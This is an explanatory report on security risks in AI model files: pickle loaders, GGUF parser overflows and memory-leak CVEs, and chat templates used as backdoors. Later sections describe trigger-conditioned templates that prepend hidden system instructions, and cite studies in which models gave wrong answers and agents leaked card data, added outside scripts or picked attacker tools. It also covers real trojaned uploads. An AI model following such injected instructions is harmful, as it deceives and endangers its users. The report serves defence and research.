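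The policies add little overhead. Writing one took between 9 and 30 seconds, and a library's maintainers need to do it only when the code changes. Enforcing the policy slowed the pickle step by an average of 2.62% relative to the loader written in Python, though Python normally uses a faster one written in C.

### Can an attacker misuse permitted functions?

A restricted loader still lets files call some functions, and an attacker might do harm by calling them in an unexpected order or with unexpected arguments. Kellas and colleagues compared this to return-to-libc attacks, in which an attacker who can't add code to a program reuses functions already in it. They knew of no such attack on PickleBall or PyTorch's restricted mode, but left open whether one is possible.

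PickleBall's perfect score against malicious models is weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who had read the policy and tailored a file to it. Nearly all of the malicious files came from a hub where attackers could expect victims to use an unrestricted loader, so their creators had no reason to avoid obvious functions such as `eval`, which runs text as Python code. PickleBall stopped these files because no policy allowed those functions.

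That attacker could also use more functions and classes than a genuine model needs. The 76 models from the Sentence Transformers library imported five different functions and classes and called two of them, but PickleBall's policy for the library permitted 1,087 imports and 61 calls.

Digregorio and colleagues have already used Keras's own permitted functions to turn off its safe mode and then run code. But Keras had allowed imports from whole modules, while PyTorch and PickleBall allow only individually listed functions and classes. Kellas and colleagues also mention PickleCloak, a tool that searches automatically for functions an attacker could reuse. Its creators aimed it at scanners' denylists, which permit everything they don't name, so its success there is weak evidence that it would work against a short allowlist.

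The known attacks on PyTorch's restricted mode have used bugs in the loading code rather than combinations of the functions it allows. CVE-2026-24747 comes closest to such a combination, because it needed no forbidden function, only an ordinary pickle instruction applied to the wrong kind of object. Misuse of allowed functions is therefore a real risk, but a much narrower one than the risk from an unrestricted pickle, at least while the list of allowed functions stays short.

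Users can loosen the restrictions by adding functions and classes to PyTorch's list of allowed ones. A file can then call an added function with arguments of the attacker's choice, and a listed class can receive whatever state the file supplies. According to a comment in the 2.6 code, PyTorch's developers left NumPy's functions off the default list because they don't control those functions.

### Where the model's code comes from

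A state dict is only a set of named tensors. To use it, a program must create a model with matching parts, then copy the tensors in with `load_state_dict`. The class that defines those parts is ordinary Python code, and the unpickler's allowlist does not apply to it.

This shift of trust matters less when the class comes from a well-known library, because the user probably trusted its developers already. But a new or unusual model may need Python files from the same repository as its weights. Whoever planted a malicious checkpoint there could have put the same code in one of those files, which pickle loaders don't inspect.

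Trustworthy model code can also mishandle data from a checkpoint. PyTorch gives the example of a program that uses this data to build a sparse tensor, which stores only selected values and their positions. If the program doesn't check for invalid positions, it may read or write outside the memory it reserved. PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* ranks safetensors as the safest format for weights but still advises users to run models from unknown developers in a sandbox.

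Hugging Face's Transformers library asks for consent before it runs Python code from a model's repository. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) describes a flaw in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1, which downloaded one such file to disk before asking. These versions did not run the file without permission, so the flaw alone did not let an attacker execute code.

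Three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models, were more serious. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a malicious repository could use them to bypass the library's protection against custom code and run its own code on any machine that loaded the model.

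## How llama.cpp reads GGUF metadata and where its parser has failed

Unlike a pickle, a GGUF file can't specify functions for the loader to call. Apart from the chat template, the main danger is that llama.cpp may use false numbers from the file without checking them when it reserves memory. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly found places where it did.

### The layout of the file

The specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, divides a file into a header, metadata, a table of tensors, padding and the tensor data.

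The header is 24 bytes long. Four bytes spell GGUF, four give the format version (currently 3), eight give the number of tensors, and eight give the number of metadata entries. No field gives the length of the whole file.

The metadata entries follow without gaps. Each has a key, a four-byte type code and a value. The 13 types are eight kinds of integer, two kinds of floating-point number, true-or-false values, strings and arrays. A string starts with its length, stored in eight bytes. An entry that sets `general.architecture` to `llama` therefore takes 45 bytes: 8 for the key's length, 20 for the key, 4 for the type, 8 for the value's length and 5 for the value. An array starts with the type and number of its elements. The longest arrays usually belong to the tokenizer, whose list of tokens often has more than 100,000 strings.

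The tensor table has one entry per tensor, with its name, number of dimensions (at most four), size along each dimension, number format and offset. The offset is measured from the start of the tensor data, not from the start of the file. A two-dimensional tensor with a 20-character name takes up 60 bytes in the table, even if its data fills many megabytes.

### Where the tensor data starts and ends

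The tensor data must start at a multiple of the alignment, which is 32 bytes unless the file sets another value. If the tables end at byte 1,000, the next multiple of 32 is 1,024, so the data starts there after 24 bytes of padding.

If the file has one 4,096 × 4,096 tensor of 16-bit numbers, the data takes up 4,096 × 4,096 × 2 = 33,554,432 bytes and ends at byte 33,555,456.

Now suppose the file is 45,000,000 bytes long. The last 11,444,544 bytes, about a quarter of the file, don't belong to any tensor, and llama.cpp never reads them as part of the model. The code-search site Searchfox has Mozilla's adapted copy of the parser from November 2025, which calculates the size of the data from the tensor table and never compares it with the length of the file. When llama.cpp builds the model, it does reject any tensor that would extend past the end of the file.

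These bytes do nothing by themselves, though an attacker can store malware there for another program to extract. A defender can find the bytes with the same arithmetic. The specification says the padding should contain only zeros, but the parser skips that too, without checking.

### What the parser checks

The parser rejects files with an unsupported version, more tensors or metadata entries than the computer can address, or a duplicate key or tensor name. It checks that each tensor has at most four dimensions, that none is negative, that the total number of elements fits in a 64-bit integer, and that the number format exists. The tensors must also follow the order of the table, with only padding between them.

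The parser differs from the specification in some details. The specification requires the alignment to be a multiple of 8, but the parser requires a power of two, so it would reject a valid alignment of 24 and accept an invalid one of 4. The parser also rejects nested arrays, which the specification allows. A checking tool that follows the specification may therefore accept files that llama.cpp rejects, or reject files that it accepts.

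The parser can do all this without reading any weights. It creates a description of each tensor without its data, and the model loader records which file holds the tensor and where its data begins, as another file on Searchfox shows. llama.cpp loads the data later.

### How keys select built-in code

The parser uses only one key, `general.alignment`. It stores the others in a list, and other parts of llama.cpp later look up the ones they need by name. The table shows some important keys, including several that Mintlify's *gguf format* lists as common. Keys that describe the model's structure begin with the name of its architecture, such as `llama`.

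| Key | Code that uses it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| `general.alignment` | GGUF parser | Where the tensor data starts and how much padding follows each tensor |
| `general.architecture` | Model loader | Which built-in architecture llama.cpp uses, and which other keys it looks up |
| `llama.block_count`, `llama.embedding_length` | Code that sets up the architecture | The number of layers and their width |
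| `tokenizer.ggml.model` | Vocabulary loader | Which built-in method splits text into tokens |
| `tokenizer.ggml.tokens` | Vocabulary loader | The text that each token stands for |
| `tokenizer.chat_template` | Template engine | The text the model receives for a conversation |
| `split.count`, `split.no` | Model loader | How many files the model consists of, and which of them this is |
| `general.name`, `general.author` | Programs that display details of the model | Labels only |

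llama.cpp compares the value of `general.architecture` with a list of names that its developers compiled into the program. The name `llama` selects one set of functions and `falcon` selects another. If the name isn't on the list, loading stops with an error. The tokenizer key works the same way.

A file can't add a function to these lists. None of the 13 value types holds machine code or a reference to a function, and the parser stops at any undefined type code. If someone put program text under an invented key such as `general.new_architecture`, llama.cpp would store the text but never use it. The chat template is the only metadata text that llama.cpp runs.

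The keys for split files are similarly limited. Developers often split a large model into several files, with names ending in, for example, `00001-of-00009.gguf`. The metadata gives only the number of files, and llama.cpp works out the other names from the first file's name. A false count can therefore make it look for a file that doesn't exist, but can't direct it to an arbitrary place on the disk.

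All this assumes that the built-in code handles the values correctly. OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025) describes a case where a malicious vocabulary could cause a buffer overflow, making the program write past the end of the memory it had reserved. The fault was in a helper function in the vocabulary code, which ran after the parser had finished. The maintainers fixed it in build b5662. Even when a file is well formed, each part of llama.cpp that uses a value has to check that the value makes sense.

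### How a wrong size becomes a memory error

Most of the parser's serious flaws involve integer overflow, which happens when a whole number is too large for the fixed number of bits used to store it. For example, an 8-bit counter can hold values from 0 to 255, so adding 200 and 100 gives 44 (300 minus 256) instead of 300.

Multiplication can cause the same problem. Suppose a loader with 8-bit sizes opens a file that lists 20 items, each needing 16 bytes of memory. The loader needs 320 bytes but calculates 320 − 256 = 64, so it reserves room for only four items. It then copies all 20, and the last 16 overwrite whatever the program has stored past the end of the reserved block.

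llama.cpp normally uses 64-bit sizes, so a genuine model never comes close to the limit. But the counts in a GGUF header also have 64 bits, and an attacker can write any number there, even in a very small file.

The remedy is to check the count before using it. The loader in the example could divide 255 by 16, round down to 15, and reject any count above that. llama.cpp now checks the numbers of tensors and metadata entries this way. A stricter check compares the count with the number of bytes left in the file. If every item takes at least one byte and only ten bytes remain, a count of 20 must be wrong, even if it causes no overflow.

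A parser makes many such calculations. It multiplies dimensions to get the number of elements, converts that to bytes, adds padding, sums the tensor sizes, and adds room for its own records. An overflow at any step can produce a memory block that is too small, even if all the earlier steps were correct.

### Parser flaws from 2024 to 2026

In January 2024 the parser had almost no checks of this kind. Neil Archibald of Databricks, a data and AI company, found six flaws and described them in *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*. Five were overflows on the heap, the memory a program reserves in blocks as it runs. The parser read the numbers of metadata entries, tensors, array elements and strings in an array from the file, and multiplied each by the size of one item without checking it first. It also added one byte to the length of every string, which could wrap round to zero. In the sixth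 flaw, the parser used an array's type code as a position in a table of sizes without checking that the table was long enough.

Databricks reported the flaws on 23 January, and the maintainers merged the fixes six days later. That same day, Francesco Benvenuto of Talos, Cisco's security research group, independently reported some of the same flaws.

Talos' *llama.cpp GGUF library info->ne heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2024) describes a parser that reserved space for four dimensions per tensor but copied as many as the file specified, so a fifth dimension was written past the end of that space. The error did not require an arithmetic overflow. A single check that the file specifies no more than four dimensions fixes an error like this.

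Talos also published crash logs that list the functions active at the time. The program crashed in the parser, which the model loader had called. llama.cpp had not yet built the model or accepted a prompt, so a victim only had to open the file.

The maintainers have since moved the parser from C to C++ and now keep most of its data in containers that track their own size. This removed several places where the old errors could occur, but the parser must still calculate sizes correctly. It failed to do so in CVE-2025-53630, the overflow mentioned earlier, which became public in July 2025. The CVE Program rates its severity 8.9 out of 10. In the same record, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, noted that a proof of concept existed but listed no attacks.

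The November 2025 copy of the parser has a check that is probably the fix. Before adding another tensor's size to the running total, the parser checks whether the result would still fit. But a few lines later, it adds space for its own tensor records to the same total without this check.

An error of this kind led to CVE-2026-27940. According to Mondoo, a security company, the flaw bypassed the 2025 fix, which had "overlooked some areas". An overflow in the same function made the parser reserve too little memory and then copy hundreds of bytes of the attacker's data past the end of it. The maintainers fixed this in build b8146. Mondoo's description doesn't identify the exact line, but the unchecked addition in the older copy fits it well.

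Another flaw (GHSA-96jg-mvhq-q7q7) came from converting a tensor's number of elements into bytes. The parser checked that the number of elements fitted in 64 bits, but an element may take two or four bytes, so the number of bytes could still be too large. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes a tensor that would need exabytes (billions of gigabytes) but for which llama.cpp calculated a size of 4 megabytes. The small size passed the later memory checks, and llama.cpp then wrote past the end of the allocated memory when it processed the tensor. Build b7824 fixes the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) rates its severity at 7.8 out of 10.

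The maintainers fixed each of these calculations after someone reported it, and the next report was about a neighbouring calculation. Some later changes are more general. A more recent copy of the parser on Hugging Face limits strings to one gibibyte (about a billion bytes) and arrays to about a billion elements. The November 2025 version has neither limit. llama.cpp's developers also test the parser with deliberately broken files. A copy of these tests on Hugging Face includes headers with a wrong version and with invalid counts of tensors and metadata entries.

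A fix in llama.cpp doesn't reach every program at once. ggml, the library that contains the parser, exists both as a separate project and as a copy inside llama.cpp. In Debian's *Bug#1109124* (2025), a packager noticed that the fix for CVE-2025-53630 had gone into the copy but not yet into the separate project. Debian couldn't just take the newest llama.cpp either, because that version no longer worked with the older ggml. Users of desktop programs that include their own llama.cpp also have to wait for a new version of the whole program.

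### The advisory of May 2026

On 15 May 2026 someone reported six further flaws to oss-security, a public mailing list for vulnerabilities in open-source software. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) credits Hermes Agent, an AI agent from Nous Research, with finding them in an automated audit of the parser. The sender published the findings the day they were discovered.

The source code contradicts some of the claims. The parser does check the type code of an array's elements, contrary to one claim, using the same test as for any other type and rejecting unknown values. It also tests for a block size of zero before it divides, contrary to the claim that a number format with that block size could make the program divide by zero. Both tests were already in the copy from November 2025, half a year before the advisory.

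The finding that the advisory rates as critical is partly right. The parser puts no upper limit on the alignment. A limit would be sensible, because without one a file can make the parser look for the tensor data far beyond the end of the file. Loading would then probably fail, because there is nothing to read there, although the advisory says the error could expose the contents of memory. The advisory's explanation of the error on 64-bit systems relies on 32-bit arithmetic, but the parser stores the alignment as a 64-bit number on those systems. The advisory's sample file gives the wrong length for a key and the wrong type for a value, so the parser would probably reject the file before using the alignment.

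The remaining claims are about smaller problems. One concerns conversions between number types, which the advisory treats as mostly theoretical. Another is that the one-gibibyte limits are too high and could let a file use up a computer's memory. The most plausible is that ggml's separate Python GGUF reader, unlike the C++ parser, doesn't limit the number of dimensions. According to Openwall, a false dimension count could make a Python tool try to read about 32 gibibytes, which would matter to people using such a tool to inspect a suspicious file.

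Nobody had replied on the list by 21 May. In their security policy from early 2026, llama.cpp's volunteer maintainers ask for private reports, at least 90 days to prepare a fix, and a working demonstration. They don't accept reports "written exclusively by AI". The advisory broke the rules on privacy and timing, and perhaps the one on AI.

The policy is ambiguous about parser flaws in general. It covers the directories that contain the parser and the Python reader, but its exclusion of untrusted models could apply to the same flaws. The developer ngxson narrowed the project's definition in January (*security*, 2026). In practice, the maintainers have published advisories for parser flaws, including CVE-2025-53630.

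Other researchers have had trouble getting a response. Tokarev and Itach found ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp and began reporting them in July 2025. The project closed several of the reports without a fix, and they eventually obtained CVE numbers through the security company VulnCheck. When they checked again on 1 June 2026, five of the ten were still present, so they published their own patches. According to an anonymous crash report on Hugging Face, the project has disabled private reporting, which would leave researchers unable to follow the older policy.

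### Crashes, exposed memory and code execution

The descriptions of these flaws often mention code execution, but a malicious file may only crash the program or expose data from its memory.

#### Crashes

The anonymous report on Hugging Face describes a 96-byte file that makes llama.cpp request more memory than it can get. llama.cpp then aborts instead of returning an error. A laptop user can delete the file and start again. But if a company runs a service that loads its customers' files, one such file can stop the service for everyone, and the service can't catch the error because the whole process ends.

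OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) records a similar problem in llama.cpp b5693 and earlier. A file can trigger an assertion, a check that deliberately ends the program if something is wrong. OSV lists a severity of 7.5, but the score is calculated as if the flaw exposes confidential data and has no effect on availability. One would expect the reverse from a failed assertion, so the score alone is a poor guide to what an attacker can do.

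#### Exposed memory

The clearest example of exposed memory is in Ollama, a popular program for running models that has its own GGUF code, written in Go. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) describes how an attacker can upload a GGUF file whose tensor table gives an offset and size that go beyond the end of the file. If the attacker then asks Ollama to quantize the model, Ollama reads past the end of the real data and treats whatever is in memory there as weights.

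It then saves the result as part of a new model. The attacker can make Ollama upload this model to a registry the attacker controls, then search its weights for secrets. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-7482*, these may include access keys, system prompts and other users' conversations. Ollama requires no password for either step. By default it accepts connections only from the same computer, but many administrators change this so that others can use the server. Ollama's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1.

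Here the attacker sends the model file to the victim's server and collects the result. Unlike the other attacks, this one doesn't require tricking anyone into downloading a model.

Go normally prevents a program from reading outside its memory. CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) explains how a very similar flaw, CVE-2026-5757, bypassed this protection. Ollama used `unsafe.Slice`, which relies on the programmer to supply the right length, and took that length from the file. When CERT/CC published its note in April 2026, it had been unable to reach Ollama's developers and knew of no patch. The two records may describe the same flaw, but if they don't, version 0.17.1 may not fix both. CERT/CC recommends restricting who can upload models.

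#### Code execution

To run code, an attacker has to control what the program does after a memory error. OSV's *CVE-2024-32878* (2024) describes a flaw that let the parser free memory using an address it had never set. A simple malicious file makes the program crash at that point, while a carefully built one might let the attacker choose the address. OSV rates the attack as complex.

An overflow is useful to an attacker only if it overwrites something important, such as the address of a function that the program will call later. That data must be next to the block that overflows, and the program must keep running long enough to use it. Archibald thought the 2024 flaws were well suited to this kind of attack. Some of them let the attacker choose the data written past the end of the block, and the strings and arrays in a file give the attacker a good deal of control over how the program arranges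 its memory.

The attacker also needs to know the memory addresses of the code or data the attack relies on. Modern operating systems load programs and libraries at random addresses, so an address that works on one computer will usually be wrong on another. Someone attacking a server over a network can sometimes use another flaw to learn the addresses and then adapt the attack. A model file is harder to adapt because the attacker finishes it before the victim opens it.

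Even with the right address, the attacker usually can't place new machine code in memory and run it, because the operating system marks data memory as non-executable. The attacker instead has to make the program run pieces of its own code in a useful order, typically by building fake objects that the program treats as real.

Tokarev and Itach's experiments show how much work it takes to get from memory corruption to running code. They attacked llama.cpp's server through a flaw that makes it use memory after freeing it. About once in 100 attempts, they filled the freed memory with their own data and made the server read from an address they had chosen. They didn't go on to run code, which would have required finding the randomized memory addresses and building a convincing fake object. They did run code in an older Android version of llama.cpp through another flaw, with the app's permissions.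 Neither flaw was in the GGUF parser, but an attacker who corrupts memory through the parser faces most of the same obstacles.

The published evidence for the parser flaws is weaker. Talos states that a malicious file "can lead to code execution", but its published logs show only a crash. Talos had run llama.cpp with AddressSanitizer, a debugging tool that stops a program at its first invalid memory access, so the test couldn't show what would have happened next. Archibald's demonstration also ended with the program aborting. These tests prove that a file could corrupt memory, and it would be unwise to assume nobody could take the attack further.

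## Chat templates as programs inside model files

llama.cpp runs a GGUF file's chat template as a program, so an attacker who changes the template doesn't need a bug in the parser. A malicious template can try to break out of the template engine that runs it and execute code on the computer, or it can add instructions to the prompt from inside the engine. A sandbox can stop a template from breaking out, but not from adding instructions, because templates are meant to add text to the prompt.

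### What a template does on each request

A chat program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with some text and a role: system, user or assistant. With every new request it hands over the whole list, and the template turns the list into a single text. This harmless Jinja2 template does so, with plain words in brackets in place of a real model's markers:

```
{% if (messages | first).role != 'system' %}(system) Answer briefly. (end) {% endif %}
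{% for m in messages %}({{ m.role }}) {{ m.content }} (end) {% endfor %}
(assistant)
```

Jinja2 carries out the instructions between `{%` and `%}`, replaces each expression in double braces with its value, and copies everything else to the output. Suppose the list contains a single message, in which the user asks for a river in Peru. The output is one line, because engines typically drop the line breaks after Jinja2's instructions:

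`(system) Answer briefly. (end) (user) Name a river in Peru. (end) (assistant)`

The template's first line checks whether the conversation starts with a system message and adds one if it doesn't. The second line writes the role, text and end marker of each message in turn. The third starts the assistant's reply, which the model then continues.

Real templates use the markers from the model's training data. *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ChatML, an OpenAI format that opens each message with one special token and closes it with another. Llama and Mistral models use different markers, and a model that receives the wrong ones gives worse answers or fails to answer. Templates for current models also have to format tool calls, switch reasoning modes on and off, and handle images, so they can be hundreds of lines long. Nearly all GGUF models include a chat template,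 according to Splunk's large-scale analysis, *Trust at Inference Time*.

The user in the example never asked for a brief answer. The chat window would show the question and the reply, but not the added sentence. Adding a default system message this way is normal, but an attacker can use the same mechanism.

### Escaping the template engine

A Jinja2 template can read the attributes of the objects it receives. In Python, even a text string has attributes that lead to Python's internals, and a template can follow them to functions that run system commands. Jinja2's standard settings don't prevent this, because a website's own developers usually write its templates and have no reason to attack it. If a program uses those settings for a stranger's template, the stranger can run code on the computer. Security researchers call this server-side template injection.

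The package llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, had this flaw because it ran the template from the GGUF file in unrestricted Jinja2. Patrick Peng's advisory on the flaw, CVE-2024-34359, appeared in May 2024, and the maintainers fixed the flaw in version 0.2.72. According to JFrog, the malicious code could run as soon as a program loaded the model, without the victim typing anything. The flaw does not affect other GGUF programs such as Ollama.

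The fixed version runs templates in Jinja2's sandbox, which checks each attribute and function a template tries to use and blocks those that lead to Python's internals. Loops, conditions and text handling still work, so genuine templates produce the same output as before. llama.cpp itself and other programs written in C++ have their own template engines. These engines don't use Python, so attacks that rely on Python's internals don't work on them, although they could have memory errors.

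Canary, a scanner for chat templates, flagged 24 dangerous ones among more than 130,000. Twenty of them tried to run code, in some cases to open a reverse shell, and would succeed only in a vulnerable loader. The other four changed what the model said under certain conditions. A sandbox would not have stopped them, because they ran no code outside the template engine.

### Adding instructions when a trigger appears

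Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described this kind of template in July 2025. According to Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation*, the company then worked with researchers at Fujitsu to test how reliably it works. This led to the 2026 paper by Fogel and colleagues, which gives a formal definition.

A model file contains the weights θ and a template T. For a conversation m, the template produces the prompt T(m). The attacker chooses a trigger phrase τ and a hidden instruction π, then replaces T with an altered template T′:

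- T′(m) = prepend(π, T(m)), if τ occurs in the user's latest message
- T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

"Prepend" means the template puts π at the start of the prompt as a system instruction, before any system prompt from the application's developer. The search for τ is case-insensitive. The change adds fewer than ten lines to the template and leaves the weights unchanged.

By definition, the two templates produce identical prompts whenever the trigger is absent, so someone could test the model with thousands of questions and find nothing unusual unless one of them contained the trigger. When the trigger is present, the template always inserts the instruction. Models usually follow it because their developers train them to give system instructions more weight than other text.

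The victim supplies the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to be present and can pick a phrase that the intended victims are likely to type anyway. In an ordinary prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or email and hopes that a model will read them. One template can contain several triggers, each with its own instruction for a different group of users.

### How 18 models responded

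Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions from SQuAD, a public dataset, under four conditions, for a total of 36,000 answers. The conditions were the original and altered templates, each with and without the trigger "please answer precisely". When the trigger was present, the altered template added an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers.

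Accuracy fell sharply only when the altered template and the trigger phrase were used together, so neither the phrase alone nor general damage to the prompt from the template explains the drop. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the original template and no trigger. Adding only the phrase or only the altered template changed it by about 1.7 percentage points. Most of this change presumably came from the phrase, since the altered template produces the same prompt as the original when there is no trigger. With both, accuracy fell to 14.8%.

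The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Accuracy with original template, no trigger | Accuracy with altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Mistral-8B | 88.4% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.8% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |

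These low scores measure how well the models obeyed the instruction to answer incorrectly. Llama-3.1-70B still had the knowledge to answer the questions, but it obeyed almost every time. In the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma families, larger models gave fewer correct answers under attack than smaller ones. The researchers found that the attack works better on models that follow instructions more faithfully, though they don't claim to have shown that one causes the other. If it does, better models will be easier to misuse in this way.

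Some of the wrong answers would be hard to spot. A model under attack gave "doctor" as the profession Nikola Tesla's father had originally planned for him, when the correct answer was "priest". Other errors would be easier to notice, such as Llama-3.1-8B's answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia and that Aldous Huxley wrote *1984*.

In another test, the hidden instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker whenever the user asked for references. Models included the address in about 90% of cases when it was meant to be visible, 81% when it was meant to be hidden in an HTML comment, and 67% when it had to be encoded first. They did not produce the address under the other three conditions.

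The researchers ran most of these tests in llama.cpp. They repeated them with three of the 18 models in Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, where success rates differed from those in llama.cpp by less than 5% on average. Switching to another inference engine therefore does not protect users if the new engine also uses the template from the file.

### What an agent may do with a hidden instruction

A chat model that obeys a hidden instruction produces misleading text, but an agent, a program in which a model can use tools, may act on the instruction. Fogel and colleagues first showed this in two demonstrations. In one, an agent built with the browser tool browser-use had to buy two items from a mock shop. The hidden instruction took effect when card fields appeared at the checkout, so the user didn't have to say anything in particular. In all four trials with a checkout, the agent sent the buyer's name,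 address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as normal. It sent nothing in the three trials without a checkout.

The other demonstration used OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. When the developer asked the agent to make a web application ready for production, the agent did the work but also added a link to an outside script, without mentioning it in its explanation. Anyone who later opened the application would have run the attacker's code in their browser, even if they had never used the model. The researchers used invented card data and their own servers, and ran only a handful of trials for each demonstration.

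They then used two public benchmarks, with 3,868 episodes in total. One of them, AgentDojo, gives an agent everyday tasks in banking, office work, Slack and travel, and checks whether it also carries out an attacker's task. The attacker's instruction is normally in an email or web page that the agent reads, but in this experiment it came from the template. Mistral-8B carried out the attacker's task in 60.9% of triggered episodes and GPT-OSS-20B in 68.9%. Without the trigger, no model did so in more than 0.8% of episodes.

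Qwen3-8B did so in only 19.2%. This model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and whenever the attack succeeded, it mentioned the hidden instruction in its reasoning and prioritised it. In most of the failures, the model either reasoned only about the user's task or reached its output limit before it finished reasoning. Fogel and colleagues therefore attribute the low figure to how the model works, not to greater safety.

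That dismissal may be too quick. In the accuracy test, the smaller Qwen3-4B answered about two thirds of the questions correctly under attack, far more than any other model. It got nine in ten right without an attack, so it can't often have run out of space, and something else may have made it less likely to obey. But the evidence is mixed, because Qwen3-8B did hardly better under attack than Mistral-8B in that test. A 19.2% attack success rate is also far too high for an agent with access to a bank account.

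Agent Security Bench gives each agent a set of genuine tools and one attacker's tool. The hidden instruction was to prefer the attacker's tool, and Mistral-8B did so in 83.0% of triggered episodes. GPT-OSS-20B did so in 33.5%, but it also chose the attacker's tool in 17.2% of episodes without an attack, so the template accounts for only about half of its result. Qwen3-8B was again the most resistant.

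Both benchmarks include defences against prompt injection, which mostly work by marking outside text as untrusted or by reminding the model of its real task. AgentDojo's defence made no measurable difference. In Agent Security Bench, two of the three defences reduced Mistral-8B's 83.0% only to 78.7% and 82.0%. The third, which warns the model against following injected instructions, reduced it to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks, even without an attack. These defences assume that the system prompt is trustworthy and that attacks come from outside, but a malicious template writes to the system prompt itself.

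### What the platforms replied

To test whether Hugging Face would detect altered templates, Fogel and colleagues uploaded several GGUF models containing them, including a version of Phi-4. The hub checked for known malware, unsafe pickle code and other suspicious content, partly with tools from Protect AI and JFrog. The scan of the Phi-4 model produced no warning. The researchers then took the models down. None of these tools was designed to evaluate the instructions in a template.

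The researchers had reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later the company replied that it considered this a matter of how it displays chat templates, not a vulnerability in its platform. It planned no immediate changes but said it might return to the issue. LM Studio received a separate report on 20 June and replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting the models they download.

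Users can only review a template if they know it exists and is a program. Most people who download a model probably assume the template is a formatting setting, if they know about it at all.

### BadTemplate leaves the condition to the model

Wang and colleagues developed a simpler attack. Their altered template always adds the same instruction to the system prompt, telling the model how to respond if a certain word or sentence appears. The model, not the template, has to detect this trigger. They changed the template in the tokenizer's files, which usually hold the template for models in other formats, so the attack isn't limited to GGUF.

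Researchers tested BadTemplate on six open models and three closed ones, using five datasets for classification tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The attack was meant to make the model choose the attacker's label whenever the trigger appeared, and it succeeded in up to 100% of cases. Developers of closed models normally apply their own templates, so a malicious file is a less likely way to attack those models.

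Unlike the conditional template, BadTemplate puts its instruction in every prompt, so a defender can find it by running the template on any harmless message and reading the output. It is harder to find by looking for suspicious program logic, because the template has no condition that tests the user's words. Hugging Face's checks also missed these templates. When Wang and colleagues asked a language model to identify malicious templates, it caught only a small fraction of them.

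### Five malicious models in November 2026

Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers altered themselves. On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for real attacks. Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

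Of the repositories, 226,310 contained GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights in total. Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) explains that Malspark requested only the beginning and end of the files. Malspark analysed 572,184 templates without running them. A manual check then excluded security tests and research samples, which left the five malicious repositories, or about one in 45,000. The scan may have missed templates that its rules didn't recognise.

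#### A trojan behind the weights

Two of the models came from an account named Mir2k, which had existed for less than a week. They were "uncensored" versions of open models, modified to remove their tendency to refuse requests. Each file had a Windows remote access trojan after its last tensor, where llama.cpp never reads. The attacker uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with clean templates, then replaced the templates on 26 November. The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every reply with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command line. This command would extract the trojan from the model file and start it.

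The trojan started only if the user copied the command into PowerShell and ran it, not when they loaded the model or chatted with it. People who run models at home often copy commands from them, but this same line was supposed to appear above every answer, whatever the question, which many users would probably have found odd.

Düzgün concluded from the program's code that, if run, the trojan could steal browser passwords, target cryptocurrency wallets, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the trojan marks its own process as system-critical, so Windows crashes if the user ends it. The publication advises anyone who finds the trojan to disconnect the computer and not to end the process.

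The attacker seems to have planned more. Mir2k also had 12 empty repositories named after models that people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. Someone searching for one of these models on its release day might have found the attacker's version first.

#### Instructions for coding agents

The other account, timdedid, published the same small Qwen3 model in three repositories and advertised it for cybersecurity work. Its template follows the pattern Fogel and colleagues defined. If the user's message contains "What is", the template inserts a fake system instruction for an agent to download and run a script.

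In an ordinary chat program, the instruction can't make anything run. The attack needs an agent with a PowerShell tool and permission to run commands, and a model that follows the instruction. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters may also fail to use the tool correctly. If all of this works, the user doesn't have to copy anything, and if the agent runs commands without asking, the user has no chance to stop it. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so nobody but the attackers knows what it would have installed.

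#### Downloads and victims

Düzgün's post correctly says that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, although its title describes the 2,428 downloads as "2400+ Victims". One person may download a model several times, and researchers and automated programs also add to the count. Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報) notes in *本地AI模型暗藏木馬！Hugging Face驚見5個惡意GGUF模型、下載逾2400次* (2026) that the number of computers the attackers infected is unknown.

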